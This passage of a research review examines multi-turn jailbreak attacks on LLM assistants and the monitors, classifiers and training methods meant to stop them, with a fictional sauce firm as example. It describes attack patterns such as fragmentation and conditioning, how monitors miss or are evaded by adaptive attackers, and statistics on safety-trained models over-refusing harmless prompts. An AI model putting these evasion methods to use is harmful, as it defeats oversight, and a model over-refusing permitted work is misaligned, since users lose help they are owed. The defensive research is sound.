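| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

In the first column, Chain of Attack ranks first and Crescendo last. In the final column, X-Teaming ranks first, Crescendo is second, and Foot-in-the-Door has dropped from second to last. The target model and goals were the same throughout.

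Across the four models in the study, the stricter budget's effect on success rates ranged from a 5 percentage point increase to a 36 point decrease. Requiring the judges to agree lowered the rates by 5 to 69 points. Most published attacks differ from one another by less than that.

Requiring three judges to agree can only lower the count, and it will reject some real successes along with the false ones, so the last column isn't the true success rate either. This rule makes the comparison fairer, but only people checking the conversations could say how many were harmful.

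The same caution applies to the system cards that developers publish with new models. Ulurmak and Kurban treat a system card as authoritative about how the developer says it ran its tests, but not as independent evidence that its model is safer than another developer's. If two companies each report a 5% attack success rate, one may have used a fixed script and the other a skilled team with a month to work.

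### What to report

Ulurmak and Kurban list six things testers must specify for any safety test's result to mean much, and four more for multi-turn tests. The right-hand column shows how the sauce firm might fill them in.

| What to report | The sauce firm's entry |
|---|---|
| Which behaviour counts as forbidden | Disclosing the recipe, or enabling somebody to identify the employee on leave |
| What the attacker can see and use | An ordinary staff login and the assistant's replies |
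| The number of attempts and when to stop | Ten conversations per goal, stopping at the first success |
| The judge, and how it treats refusals and partial answers | A solver who sees what the assistant disclosed, with two people checking a sample |
| The effect on harmless use | The share of benign twins that get a proper answer |
| The exact system | Model version, standing instructions, settings and the records it can open |
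| Multi-turn: the maximum number of turns | Ten |
| Multi-turn: whether the attacker sees hidden safety signals | No |
| Multi-turn: whether the conversation resets between attempts | Yes, including any memory of earlier sessions |
| Multi-turn: whether success needs one harmful reply or a completed task | A completed task, whether in one reply or several |

They also ask for the success rate per attempt as well as the total, a margin of error, and a description of how much the attempts differed. Ten nearly identical conversations are a much weaker test than ten that use different approaches.

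Some of these entries depend on the type of attack. Clearing the assistant's memory between attempts makes them easier to compare, but it would hide a leak that builds up over several sessions. When testing for that kind of leak, the firm should treat the whole series of sessions as one attempt and clear the memory only when the series ends.

Once the firm has fixed every entry, it can run the test with and without the reminder about colleagues' records. If the attacks clearly succeed less often with the reminder, and managers with a good reason still get their answers, the reminder is worth keeping.

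## Detecting harm that builds up over a conversation

The sauce firm can learn what an attacker could do by testing a copy of its staff assistant, but it also has to detect attacks on the real one. Session-level monitors, which score the conversation so far, differ in what they read, how much they cost to run and how early they can raise an alarm.

### What each kind of monitor reads

The simplest monitor is a weighted sum of warning signals. Mishra and colleagues calculate three after every turn: how far the conversation has moved from its opening, how much the assistant has disclosed, and whether its refusals are becoming rarer. They put each signal on a scale from 0 to 1 and combine them:

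score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × decline in refusals

When signals are combined in a fixed sum, a security team can easily see which one caused an alarm. But the sum can't, for example, give drift more weight when disclosures are also rising.

CRA-Net, from the same paper, is a small neural network that can learn this. It has about 52,000 parameters, far fewer than even a small language model. After each turn it receives eight numbers: the three signals, the length of the reply, the position of the turn, the count of newly mentioned people and places, the probability that the reply was a refusal, and the score from any turn-level filter the firm already has. It keeps a summary of the earlier turns and updates its risk score. It doesn't process the text itself, so it can't use any information that the eight numbers don't capture.

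A guard model reads the transcript itself, as does a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, given written instructions on what to look for. Either could in principle work out who is on medical leave by combining the staff list, the rota and the holiday calendar, because all three answers are in the transcript.

The fifth design is a classifier that reads the conversation along with each answer as the assistant writes it, so it can stop a forbidden answer partway through.

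| Monitor | What it reads | Reported cost | Earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Three signals per turn | 73 ms per turn in an eight-turn session | After a reply |
| Small trained model | Eight numbers per turn | 0.2 ms per session, plus the signals | After a reply |
| Guard model | The transcript | 84 ms for Llama Guard 3, about 1.2 s for Qwen3Guard | After a reply, if run every turn |
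| General model | The transcript | $0.0003 and 1 to 3 s per session | After a reply, if run every turn |
| Classifier in context | Each answer and the conversation before it | 3.5% of the computing cost of the system it replaced | During a reply |

Mishra and colleagues present CRA-Net as the lightweight choice, but the 0.2 milliseconds don't include calculating the signals. With that step included, a new turn takes nearly as long to process as Llama Guard 3 takes to read the whole eight-turn transcript. In a session of 128 turns, the signals took 1.7 seconds per turn because the program recalculated them from the beginning each time. Saving the earlier results would probably fix that. The timings for the guard models are rough too. The researchers timed Llama Guard only five times, and their timing table has no entry for Qwen3Guard, although the text gives a figure.

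The paper also criticises guard models and general models for giving only one score at the end of a session, when it is too late to intervene. The test ran them only once per session, but a firm could run the same model after every turn. If cost is proportional to the amount of text, rereading an eight-turn conversation after every turn costs about 4.5 times as much as reading it once at the end.

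### A dataset that anyone could sort by counting turns

Before building their own benchmark, Mishra and colleagues tested the weighted sum on CoSafe, a public collection of 1,800 conversations. It scored a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.9999, which makes the problem look solved.

All 750 gradual attacks in the collection had three turns and the other 1,050 conversations had one, so a program that only counted turns would have scored 1.0000. The researchers then replaced the one-turn conversations with 132 harmless three-turn chats, and the weighted sum's score fell to 0.083. It ranked harmless chats above attacks nearly every time, because the drift signal reacts to any change of subject.

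Many of the one-turn conversations were also harmful, since they directly requested forbidden content. GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.659 on the collection, and it may have lost marks for correctly recognising those requests as harmful. In a separate check, the threshold that suited CoSafe flagged all 120 ordinary chats.

Mishra and colleagues report all this and don't count the 0.9999 as evidence for their method. When a vendor quotes a similar number, it is worth taking a few minutes to check whether turn count alone does as well.

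### The benchmark with benign twins

CRA-Bench removes the length problem by giving all 1,200 of its original conversations eight turns. Each of the three types has 200 attacks and 200 benign twins. Of the 1,200 conversations, 720 were used for training and 240 for setting each detector's threshold at the level that caught 90% of the attacks. The table below shows the results on the remaining 240, with the AUROC for each type in the last three columns.

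| Detector | AUROC overall | Benign twins flagged | Fragmentation | Conditioning | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 66.7% | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.159 |
| Drift signal alone | 0.553 | 66.7% | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Trained model | 0.993 | 0.8% | 0.959 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trained model, type-blind | 0.919 | 29.2% | 0.534 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.000 | 0.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

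The weighted sum did well on two types but still flagged two-thirds of the benign twins. Its three scores by type average 0.71, but its overall score is lower because one threshold has to apply to every type. An attack must therefore score higher than the harmless conversations of all types, and a firm can't choose a threshold by type without already knowing the type of attack.

The "type-blind" model is a variant of CRA-Net meant to avoid relying on quirks of one attack type. During training, a second network predicts the attack type from the model's internal summary of the conversation, and the training penalises the model when the type is easy to predict. The variant did worse on this test, especially on fragmentation.

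It did raise the alarm earlier, with an average of 3.7 turns left in the session, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary trained model. Some of that difference is probably because it is quicker to flag any conversation, since it also flagged 29% of the twins. The ordinary model's alarm would often reach the security team around the sixth turn, when the marketing employee already had most of her recipe.

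### Why harmless chats about Marie Curie looked like leaks

An AUROC of 0.159 means that a random aggregation attack outscored a random benign twin only 16% of the time.

Mishra and colleagues attribute this result to the names in the conversations. The attacks collect facts about invented people, while their twins are about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. The disclosure signal counts the people and places that a name-extraction program recognises, and the program recognises far more of them in a reply about a famous scientist. A history lesson therefore looks like a bigger leak than a profile of a private person. The same error would occur at the sauce firm if an employee asked for a history of the company, full of founders, towns and dates.

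The explanation is plausible but, judging by the paper's own figures, probably not the main one. When the researchers removed the disclosure signal from the sum, the aggregation score fell from 0.159 to 0.000. When they removed the drift signal instead, it rose to 0.678. So the drift signal was the main cause of the low score, presumably because a chat about a scientist's life moves further from its opening than a series of questions about one target, and replacing the famous names might not fix the monitor.

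The 0.000 also means that every twin outscored every attack, so reversing the drift signal would have separated the aggregation conversations perfectly. A single crude number is unlikely to separate real leaks, whichever way it is read.

### New wording and new types of attack

The benchmark's conversations came from a small set of templates. Only 1,197 of its 9,600 user messages were distinct, and one message appeared 200 times. A trained model could therefore learn the templates instead of the attacks.

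To check, Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of each of the 75 templates and rebuilt the benchmark. The trained model's score fell from 0.993 to 0.829, and the share of benign twins it flagged rose from 0.8% to 42.5%. On fragmentation it scored 0.417, worse than guessing. The type-blind model stayed at 0.919 and flagged 17.5% of the benign twins, so the penalty that had hurt it on the original wording helped it on the paraphrases.

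Both trained models also have a penalty that discourages them from relying on the length of the conversation. Leaving it out lowered the score from 0.993 to 0.881 on the original wording but raised it from 0.829 to 0.931 on the paraphrased wording. The results look less settled when one small change in training moves the two scores about 0.1 in opposite directions, and a firm that trains its own copy should expect different scores.

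A harder test is to train the model on all but one type of attack and then evaluate it on the omitted type. The table gives the AUROC on that type.

| Type left out | Trained on two types, original wording | Trained on two types, paraphrased | Trained on four types, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | 0.447 | 0.161 | 0.339 |
| Conditioning | 1.000 | 0.914 | 1.000 |
| Aggregation | 0.000 | 0.076 | 0.418 |
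| Persona priming | – | – | 0.745 |
| Context stuffing | – | – | 0.636 |

Detection of conditioning holds up because refusals fall in much the same way whatever the subject. Scores for fragmentation and aggregation stay below 0.5 even after training on four other types. Mishra and colleagues accept this and don't claim that CRA-Net can protect against types it hasn't been trained on. This limitation matters a good deal for scope creep, which the benchmark leaves out.

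### Attacks from outside the benchmark

To test whether a model trained on template conversations can recognise other people's attacks, Mishra and colleagues compared the 750 CoSafe attacks, which they describe as human-written, with 222 harmless chats from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations shared by users. All the attacks and chats had three turns.

| Detector | AUROC on outside attacks |
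|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.063 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.695 |
| Trained model | 0.919 |
| Trained model, type-blind | 0.929 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.997 |

The best trained variant did well for a model that had not been trained on these attacks, but Qwen3Guard, a small open guard model from Alibaba, did better without any training on the benchmark. On the paraphrased benchmark with five types, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 had scored nearly the same, at 0.992 and 0.996. A firm choosing between them based on synthetic conversations would have had no reason to avoid Llama Guard 3, which dropped to 0.695 on these attacks.

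The attacks in this test come from one collection and the harmless chats from another, so a detector could score well by picking up differences in style between the collections. CoSafe has a more severe version of this problem. The results for Qwen3Guard also appear inconsistent. The paper reports that it had to flag 100% of the harmless chats to catch 90% of the attacks. A detector with that result could not score above 0.95, even with the most generous treatment of ties, so either the 100% figure or the reported score must be wrong or depend on an unusual rule for setting the threshold.

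A detector with a high AUROC can also miss most attacks at a fixed threshold. The ordinary trained model had an AUROC of 0.919 on the outside attacks, but at the threshold chosen on the benchmark it caught only 20.7% of them, while flagging 1.8% of the harmless chats. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the outside attacks all score lower than the benchmark attacks, they can still rank above the harmless chats but fall below the threshold.

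With a threshold low enough to catch 90% of attacks, the model would also have flagged 16.2% of the harmless chats. To find that threshold, a firm would need a few hundred labelled attacks of the kind it will face, and most firms don't have them.

### Setting the threshold on harmless conversations

Most firms do have plenty of harmless conversations, so Mishra and colleagues recommend starting from those. They scored 1,000 ShareGPT chats with the type-blind model and chose a threshold that flagged no more than 1% of them. They report, as their deployment-ready result, that the model flagged none of the chats at this threshold and caught every attack in the paraphrased benchmark.

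Taken as printed, the numbers are a poor basis for trusting the model with real staff.

The threshold was 0.492. At 0.476, the same model flagged all 1,000 harmless chats, so every one of them scored at most 0.016 below the threshold. A slight change in how people write could therefore get nearly everyone flagged. The paper also says the model caught 90% of benchmark attacks at 0.476 and 100% at 0.492. These can't both be measurements, because raising a threshold can't catch more attacks. Perhaps the 90% was only a target.

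They also used the same 1,000 chats to choose the threshold and to count the false alarms, which biases the count downward. Even if they had found no false alarms in 1,000 new chats, the true rate could still be 0.3%. In a related check using a threshold from the original benchmark, the type-blind model flagged no harmless chats according to the text, but 60% of them according to the table.

The recommendation itself is sensible. The sauce firm could score a few thousand of its past conversations, set the threshold on half of them and count the false alarms on the other half. It would then know how many false alarms to expect, but not how many attacks it would miss.

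### When almost every conversation is harmless

Half the conversations in the benchmark are attacks. In real use the share is far smaller, and this changes what an alarm means. If a share π of sessions is harmful, the chance that a flagged session really is harmful is:

P(harmful | flagged) = (caught × π) / (caught × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful and the ordinary trained model performs as it did on the outside attacks. A million sessions then contain 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones.

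| Threshold | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Set on the benchmark | 21 of 100 | About 18,000 |
| Lowered to catch 90% | 90 of 100 | About 162,000 |

At the benchmark's threshold, about one alarm in 870 is real. At two minutes per conversation, the security team would spend 600 hours reading to find 21 attacks, and would miss the other 79. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1.8% to about 0.002%.

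The one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption, and the 1.8% false-alarm rate comes from four flagged chats out of 222, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 4.5%. Even a rate of 0.5% would produce about 5,000 false alarms. Under any realistic adjustment to these figures, a flag from this monitor alone would not be enough to accuse anyone.

The first monitor could still select conversations for closer review. Having GPT-4o-mini read all 18,000 flagged sessions would cost about $5 at the price in the paper. But this second stage can only remove false alarms, because it never receives the 79 attacks that the first monitor let through. A first stage should therefore have a low threshold and pass on far more conversations than are likely to be harmful.

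### Whether a general model costs too much

GPT-4o-mini made no mistakes on the benchmark, but Mishra and colleagues treat it as an upper limit rather than a real option. They say that at about $0.0003 a session it "cannot be deployed at moderate scale". But a million sessions at that price cost $300. Reading each conversation after every turn would raise the cost to roughly $1,350, still much less than the cost of 600 hours of a security team's time.

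Their other objections are better. Making the assistant wait one to three seconds for a verdict before it replies is annoying, although a monitor can avoid this by running in the background and raising its alarm slightly late. Sending staff conversations to another company is a real privacy problem, unless the firm's assistant already runs on that company's model. A firm that wants to keep everything on its own computers can run an open guard model.

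GPT-4o-mini's perfect score is a reason to doubt the benchmark. It is a small, old model, and two guard models not trained for the task also scored nearly perfectly. A test can't show which model is best at judging transcripts if all of them get nearly perfect scores. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, so in the second version it was partly classifying text it had written. This can't fully explain the score, because it also scored 1.000 on the original templates. The paper gives no result for GPT-4o-mini on the outside attacks, where a perfect score would have meant more.

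The comparison also lacks an ordinary guard model that reads one turn at a time. The argument for session-level monitors is that turn-level filters miss these attacks, and the paper's definition requires every turn to pass the filter. But the fragmentation template ends with a request to put the parts together, which a filter might well catch without seeing the earlier turns. Until someone tests a turn-level guard model on the 600 attacks, we won't know how many of them require a session-level monitor to detect.

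### Checking each answer while the assistant writes it

Anthropic's monitor focuses on the model's answer instead of the whole session. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It used separate classifiers for the user's message and the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past both classifiers by scattering a request through a longer text, or by getting the model to answer in disguised language that looked harmless without the question.

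The new version has an *exchange classifier*, which reads the model's reply in the context of the conversation as it is being written. To test it, the company had people search for a single method that would get detailed answers to most of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got usable answers to more than five. The old system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000. The new rate is about half the old one, but with only two failures the difference could be chance. The new system cost about 50% more to run because it used a larger model to check the answers.

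Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computing power needed by using two stages. The first is a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the assistant's internal activity. The model has already calculated those numbers to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange and the system combines both scores. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to this second stage, and the whole system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier.

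Training the probe raises a problem that every monitor of this kind shares. The label covers the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin quite innocently, and a model that learns to call the innocent part harmful will raise false alarms. CRA-Net deals with this by giving later turns more weight in training, so that the first of eight turns counts an eighth as much as the last. The probe uses its own scores instead:

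wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σ exp(zₛ / τ)

Here zₜ is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. The sum runs over every position s in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, two positions scoring −2 and 3 get weights of 0.7% and 99.3%. Training therefore hardly penalises the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. It does penalise a high score in a harmless exchange, because that score gets nearly all the weight.

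The company ran the finished system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, recording what it would have blocked. The system flagged 0.05% of real queries. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious failure in roughly 198,000 attempts. They found no method that produced all eight answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

These numbers are much better than any in the benchmark, but the classifiers have a narrower job because they cover only those weapons. All the researchers work at Anthropic. Few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, which helps to keep the flag rate low, whereas the sauce firm's staff ask about rotas all the time. The approach should work against the driver, since the recipe appears in the assistant's last reply. It would be much less useful against the employee who compared a staff list with a rota, because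 that conversation contains no harmful content for a classifier to detect.

### An assistant that assesses the conversation before it replies

The assistant can also do the monitoring itself. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to write a hidden assessment before every reply. The model lists any signs of manipulation from a set of 11, then writes the best case that the user is honest and the best case that the user is attacking, and scores each case out of ten. It then gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers fully at 1 or 2, gives a limited answer at 3 and declines at 4 or 5.

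The model has to argue both for and against the conversation being an attack, which is meant to stop it from deciding too soon. If it argued only that the conversation was an attack, it might refuse a manager who has a good reason to ask about absences.

The researchers ran seven automated multi-turn attacks on 120 harmful goals. They also counted how often the model fully answered harmless prompts about sensitive subjects with each defence in place.

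| Defence | Average attack success rate | Sensitive but harmless prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted to conversations | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| STAIR, another reasoning defence | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

Crescendo attacks succeeded less often against STAIR (10.0%) than against TRACE (14.2%), but STAIR fully answered only slightly more than half of the harmless prompts. When Miah and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen3-8B, a different small model, average attack success fell from 77.0% to 13.8%, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model.

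TRACE found signs of manipulation in 4% of attack conversations at the first turn and 85% by the seventh, and almost none in ordinary chats. The prompts about sensitive subjects were single messages, so they don't show how TRACE handles the harder case of an honest person who has been discussing a sensitive subject for seven turns.

TRACE's hidden assessment also delays every reply, even when an employee is only asking about holidays. The assessment averaged 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 under attack, and the user has to wait for all of them before the reply begins. A monitor running in the background would not add this delay.

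### Attackers who adapt to the monitor

Most of these results come from attacks not designed to evade the monitor being tested. Mishra and colleagues describe three tests in which an attacker pads the conversation, rewords it or obscures the names in it, but publish no results for these tests.

The closest evidence comes from the five-type benchmark, in which the persona-priming and context-stuffing conversations were written to defeat the drift signal. The weighted sum scored 0.268 and 0.255 on these two types, so it ranked most of the attacks below the harmless conversations. The trained model scored 0.864 and 0.974, but it had been trained on examples of both types, which it wouldn't have for a new kind of attack.

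Anthropic's paid testers found no method that got answers to all eight questions past the two-stage system that came before the probe. Experts outside the paid testing programme then found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A clean result from one group of attackers therefore depends as much on their time and skill as on the monitor.

TRACE worked fairly well against two attacks that weren't in its training, which succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time, compared with an average of 12.5% for the five that were. But all seven attacks predate TRACE. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the 11 signs could try to avoid them or attack the hidden assessment itself.

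The firm can make this harder by keeping its thresholds private and combining monitors that use different inputs. Anthropic's probe and its separate classifier worked better together than either alone, partly because they made different mistakes. Mishra and colleagues also suggest treating repeated near misses as a warning, so that a user can't stay just below the alarm threshold indefinitely. These measures don't help if the attacker opens a new session, because every monitor described here checks one conversation at a time.

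## Responding to a flagged conversation, and training models for long ones

Attacks are so rare that most conversations a monitor flags will be harmless. The sauce firm should therefore start with a response that an honest employee will hardly notice, and keep harsher ones for sessions with stronger evidence of an attack. Mishra and colleagues list several responses, from a gentle nudge to human review, but they call their deployment plans hypotheses to be tested. To choose a response for each type of attack, the firm mostly needs to work out what the attack depends on.

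### From a question to an account review

The mildest response is to ask what the user is trying to do, which takes the user one extra message to answer. When the dispatch supervisor moves from the leave policy to the report for accounts, the assistant can ask what she needs the report for. If she is looking into an error, it can refer her to payroll without opening anybody's record. This suits scope creep because it gives an honest user a chance to notice that she has moved away from her original task, and it gives the monitor an updated purpose to compare her requests with.

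In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested how much an explanation helps honest users. They took 398 requests that sound harmful but have an innocent purpose, such as a marketing student's question about how people impersonate celebrities online. A simulated user then continued each conversation with one of 14 models. In their first replies, the models supplied 10.5% to 37.6% of the information the innocent purpose called for. The range was 37.0% to 75.2% in conversations where the user explained the purpose, and 15.3% to 49.6% where the user only pushed back, reworded the request or made small talk.

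The table shows where four of the models improved and where they got worse. The harm score runs from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as harmful.

| Model | Useful information at first (%) | After an explanation (%) | Harm score at first | After an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 37.6 | 74.8 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 10.5 | 52.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 49.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
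| Qwen3-Next 80B | 30.6 | 75.2 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

The harm score is for the worst reply in each conversation, so it cannot fall as a conversation gets longer. That accounts for only part of the increase, since scores rose less when the user explained nothing. Zheng and colleagues also found that conversations reached similar levels of harm whether or not the model began with a flat refusal, so a firm would gain little by refusing first instead of asking.

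Every simulated user in the study was honest, but an attacker can give the same explanation. The assistant should use the explanation to decide how to help, but shouldn't release a colleague's record because of it.

A confirmation goes a step further than asking. For example, a notice could say that the next request will open a personnel record and that the firm logs such access. This also suits scope creep, since somebody who drifted there by accident will probably stop. Stronger authentication, such as a second login step, would stop a stranger at an unlocked computer but not the marketing employee, who is who she claims to be. Both measures take honest staff a few seconds, and if the notices appear too often, people will click through them without reading.

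The firm can also restrict the assistant to less sensitive documents as the risk score rises, as Mishra and colleagues suggest. This is the best response to aggregation leakage, and to fragmentation when the parts come from the firm's own files, because the assistant can't disclose records it has no access to. But the restriction has to come early enough. The employee who wanted to know who was ill had the missing name after two answers, the staff list and the rota. Blocking access to the holiday calendar at that point would only have left him less sure why that person was absent.

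A limit set in advance works better. The assistant could tell most staff that accounts has cover this week, and give the names only to the people who arrange the cover. Such limits can get in the way of people like the new cook, who needs the kettle settings. Setting them by role instead of by suspicion reduces this problem, because the cook keeps his access even if a monitor wrongly flags him.

Passing the session to a stricter model is a suitable response to behavioural conditioning, provided that the new model doesn't just continue the old conversation. If it receives the earlier concessions as its own replies, they may weaken its refusals too, so the firm can instead have it judge the last request alone. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's test, removing the history helped much more on GPT-4o Mini than on GPT-5, which often answered the request anyway. Removing the history also discards context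 that honest users have given. The employee who had mentioned a customer's nut allergy would have to explain it again, to a model more inclined to refuse her.

Ending the session removes the history, so the assistant should go back to refusing the driver. But in Li and colleagues' general model of an attack, the attacker keeps a strategy as well as a conversation history. A reset clears the history only on the assistant's side, so the driver can start again knowing which approaches worked. The reset is more useful if the firm also carries a warning over to his next session and clears any memory the assistant keeps. An innocent employee could lose an hour's work on a rota when the firm ends a session, so the firm should at least let people save a draft.

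The most severe response is for a person to review the account. Only this response can uncover fragmentation spread over several sessions, because somebody has to compare the marketing employee's questions side by side. The review intrudes on her privacy and can harm her standing at work even if it clears her. A reviewer should start with the flagged topic, and a monitor's score alone should never be grounds for discipline.

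### What a fresh start can undo

The table compares the effect of a new session on each type with a response that gets closer to the cause.

| Type | Effect of a new session | A better-targeted response |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | None on the answers the user already has | Limit the details the assistant can look up, and review linked sessions |
| Behavioural conditioning | The model loses the record of its concessions and usually refuses again | Judge the last request without its history |
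| Aggregation leakage | None, because the user already knows the facts | Limit access to the records by role, in advance |
| Scope creep | Brief, because the user can open with the later question | Ask for the purpose again, and keep a fixed limit on the records |

Once the answers have identified the employee on medical leave, nothing the firm does inside the chat can help. The firm can't change the secret the way it could change a leaked password. It may need to tell the employee what happened and ask the colleague who found out to keep it private.

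When a conversation is flagged, the firm often won't know which type of attack it is facing. Temporarily blocking access to the most sensitive records is a reasonable first step, because it limits further damage from all four types and is easy to reverse.

### Training a model on attack conversations

A developer can also train the model to resist these conversations. The simplest method is to collect successful attacks, replace the harmful replies with refusals, and train the model on the corrected versions.

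Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *X-Teaming*. They used their automated attack to turn 10,000 harmful requests in 13 categories into 30,000 conversations, called XGuard-Train. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 14,000 of these conversations mixed with general data, and compared it with versions trained on general data alone or with SafeMTData, an older and smaller collection from the ActorAttack paper. The table gives attack success rates.

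| Training data | X-Teaming attack (%) | ActorAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General data only | 80.5 | 44.0 |
| With SafeMTData | 93.7 | 8.9 |
| With XGuard-Train | 52.2 | 18.9 |

The attacker had more attempts against the two safety-trained models than against the first, so the first column isn't a fair comparison. The paper's text gives 49.1% and 22.6% for those two, presumably with the same number of attempts as for the 80.5%. If so, XGuard-Train cut the success rate from 80.5% to 22.6%, and giving the attacker more attempts raised it back to 52.2%.

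The training also reduced performance on ordinary tasks, though not for every model. Llama's score on school mathematics problems stayed at 59%, but Qwen-2.5-7B's fell from 70% to 63% with XGuard-Train and to 33% with SafeMTData.

In another of the paper's comparisons, training a Llama-3-8B model on SafeMTData protected it well against ActorAttack, the attack the data came from, but not against X-Teaming, a new one, apparently because the model had learned to recognise only one style of conversation. ActorAttack succeeded 21.4% of the time against the trained model, compared with 79.0% against the model without this training. X-Teaming succeeded 91.8% of the time against the trained model and 85.5% against the other.

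### Making the model commit to a decision

A newer method trains the decision to refuse as well as the wording of the refusal. In October 2026, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, had the model assess what the user wants, write COMPLY or REFUSE, and only then reply. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries several outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Each training conversation grew from a request that the researchers already knew to be harmful or harmless, so a simple rule could check the decision without another model as judge:

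reward = 1 if the last decision is correct and a reply follows it, otherwise 0

The rule requires a reply because otherwise the model could earn the reward by writing REFUSE and stopping. The researchers also had to limit the length of each reply. When only the whole conversation had a limit, the model learned to answer the easy early questions at such length that it had no room left for the hard ones.

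A second version added safe redirection as a third option and used a judge model to score the final reply. The table compares both versions with the untrained models. XSTest and XSB measure how often a model refuses harmless prompts.

| Model | Training | Attacks handled safely, average (%) | Human-written attacks handled safely (%) | XSTest refusals (%) | XSB refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
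| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rule | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Judge | 92.9 | 71.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rule | 93.4 | 75.2 | 26.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Judge | 87.6 | 63.1 | 16.8 | 42.6 |

The safety gains are large, but the trained models still handled only 58.5% to 75.2% of the human-written attacks safely. All the attacks were fixed scripts, so the attacker couldn't respond to a refusal, a limitation that Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Three of the four trained models refuse at least half of the harmless prompts in XSB, which makes it hard to accept the researchers' description of the loss of helpfulness as modest. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, but the researchers tested those outside the chat format, where safety training has little effect.

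Most of the improvement seems to come from the written decision. With the assessment but no written decision, the trained Llama model resisted human-written attacks less well than the untrained one.

### Why safer models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal can also begin partway through a conversation. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), which introduced XSB, gives the example of a language lesson in which the model follows several instructions and then refuses a safe one.

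When Ma and colleagues added more harmless conversations to the training data, over-refusal fell only slightly. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation. During safety training, a model also learns to associate refusal with harmless features of the harmful examples, such as their subject. Even after training on general harmless data, the model may still refuse innocent requests that resemble those examples. Ma and colleagues took their harmless conversations from UltraChat, a general collection, and matched them to the attacks in form and length.

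Miah and colleagues trained TRACE, the defence that writes a hidden assessment before each reply, on 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harder ones that were sensitive but harmless. These 600 build up over as many as three turns to a question that sounds risky but deserves an answer, so the model can't treat every escalation as an attack. The scoring rules penalise rating the risk one level too low twice as heavily as rating it one level too high, but they also give a flat refusal of a harmless request the lowest mark for the reply.

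TRACE answered as many sensitive but harmless prompts after training as before. Its tests differ from those in *ShallowDefend*, so the results don't prove that the 600 conversations made the difference, but they are a good reason to include some in training. For the sauce firm, these would be allergy questions and requests from managers arranging cover, because they are the harmless conversations that most resemble the attacks on it.

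A firm that uses another company's model usually can't retrain it, but it can instruct the assistant to write an assessment and decision. Without any training, this raised the share of attacks that Qwen3-8B handled safely from 46.1% to 71.8%, though refusals on XSB also rose from 15.6% to 37.9%.

Another option leaves the model unchanged and adds a small scoring program, called a critic. In *Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026), the model writes several guesses about the user's intentions at every turn. The critic estimates how well the rest of the conversation would go if the model acted on each guess, and the system favours the guesses with higher scores. Belaire and colleagues argue that no fixed balance between helping and refusing can suit both honest and hostile users. With this method, an honest explanation can lower suspicion of the user, and a later request can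 raise it again. The extra guesses take time and computing power at every turn.

None of these methods would help much with the employee who compared the staff list with the rota, because it was right to answer each of his questions.

### The record for reviewers

A reviewer who opens a case three months later needs to know what the monitor measured and which rules applied at the time. Mishra and colleagues suggest that, for every turn, the log include the time, session identifier, policy version, each warning signal and the combined score. The firm should add the model version, the records the assistant opened, the response it chose and the reviewer's final verdict. Without the verdicts, the firm can't tell how many of its interventions were mistakes.

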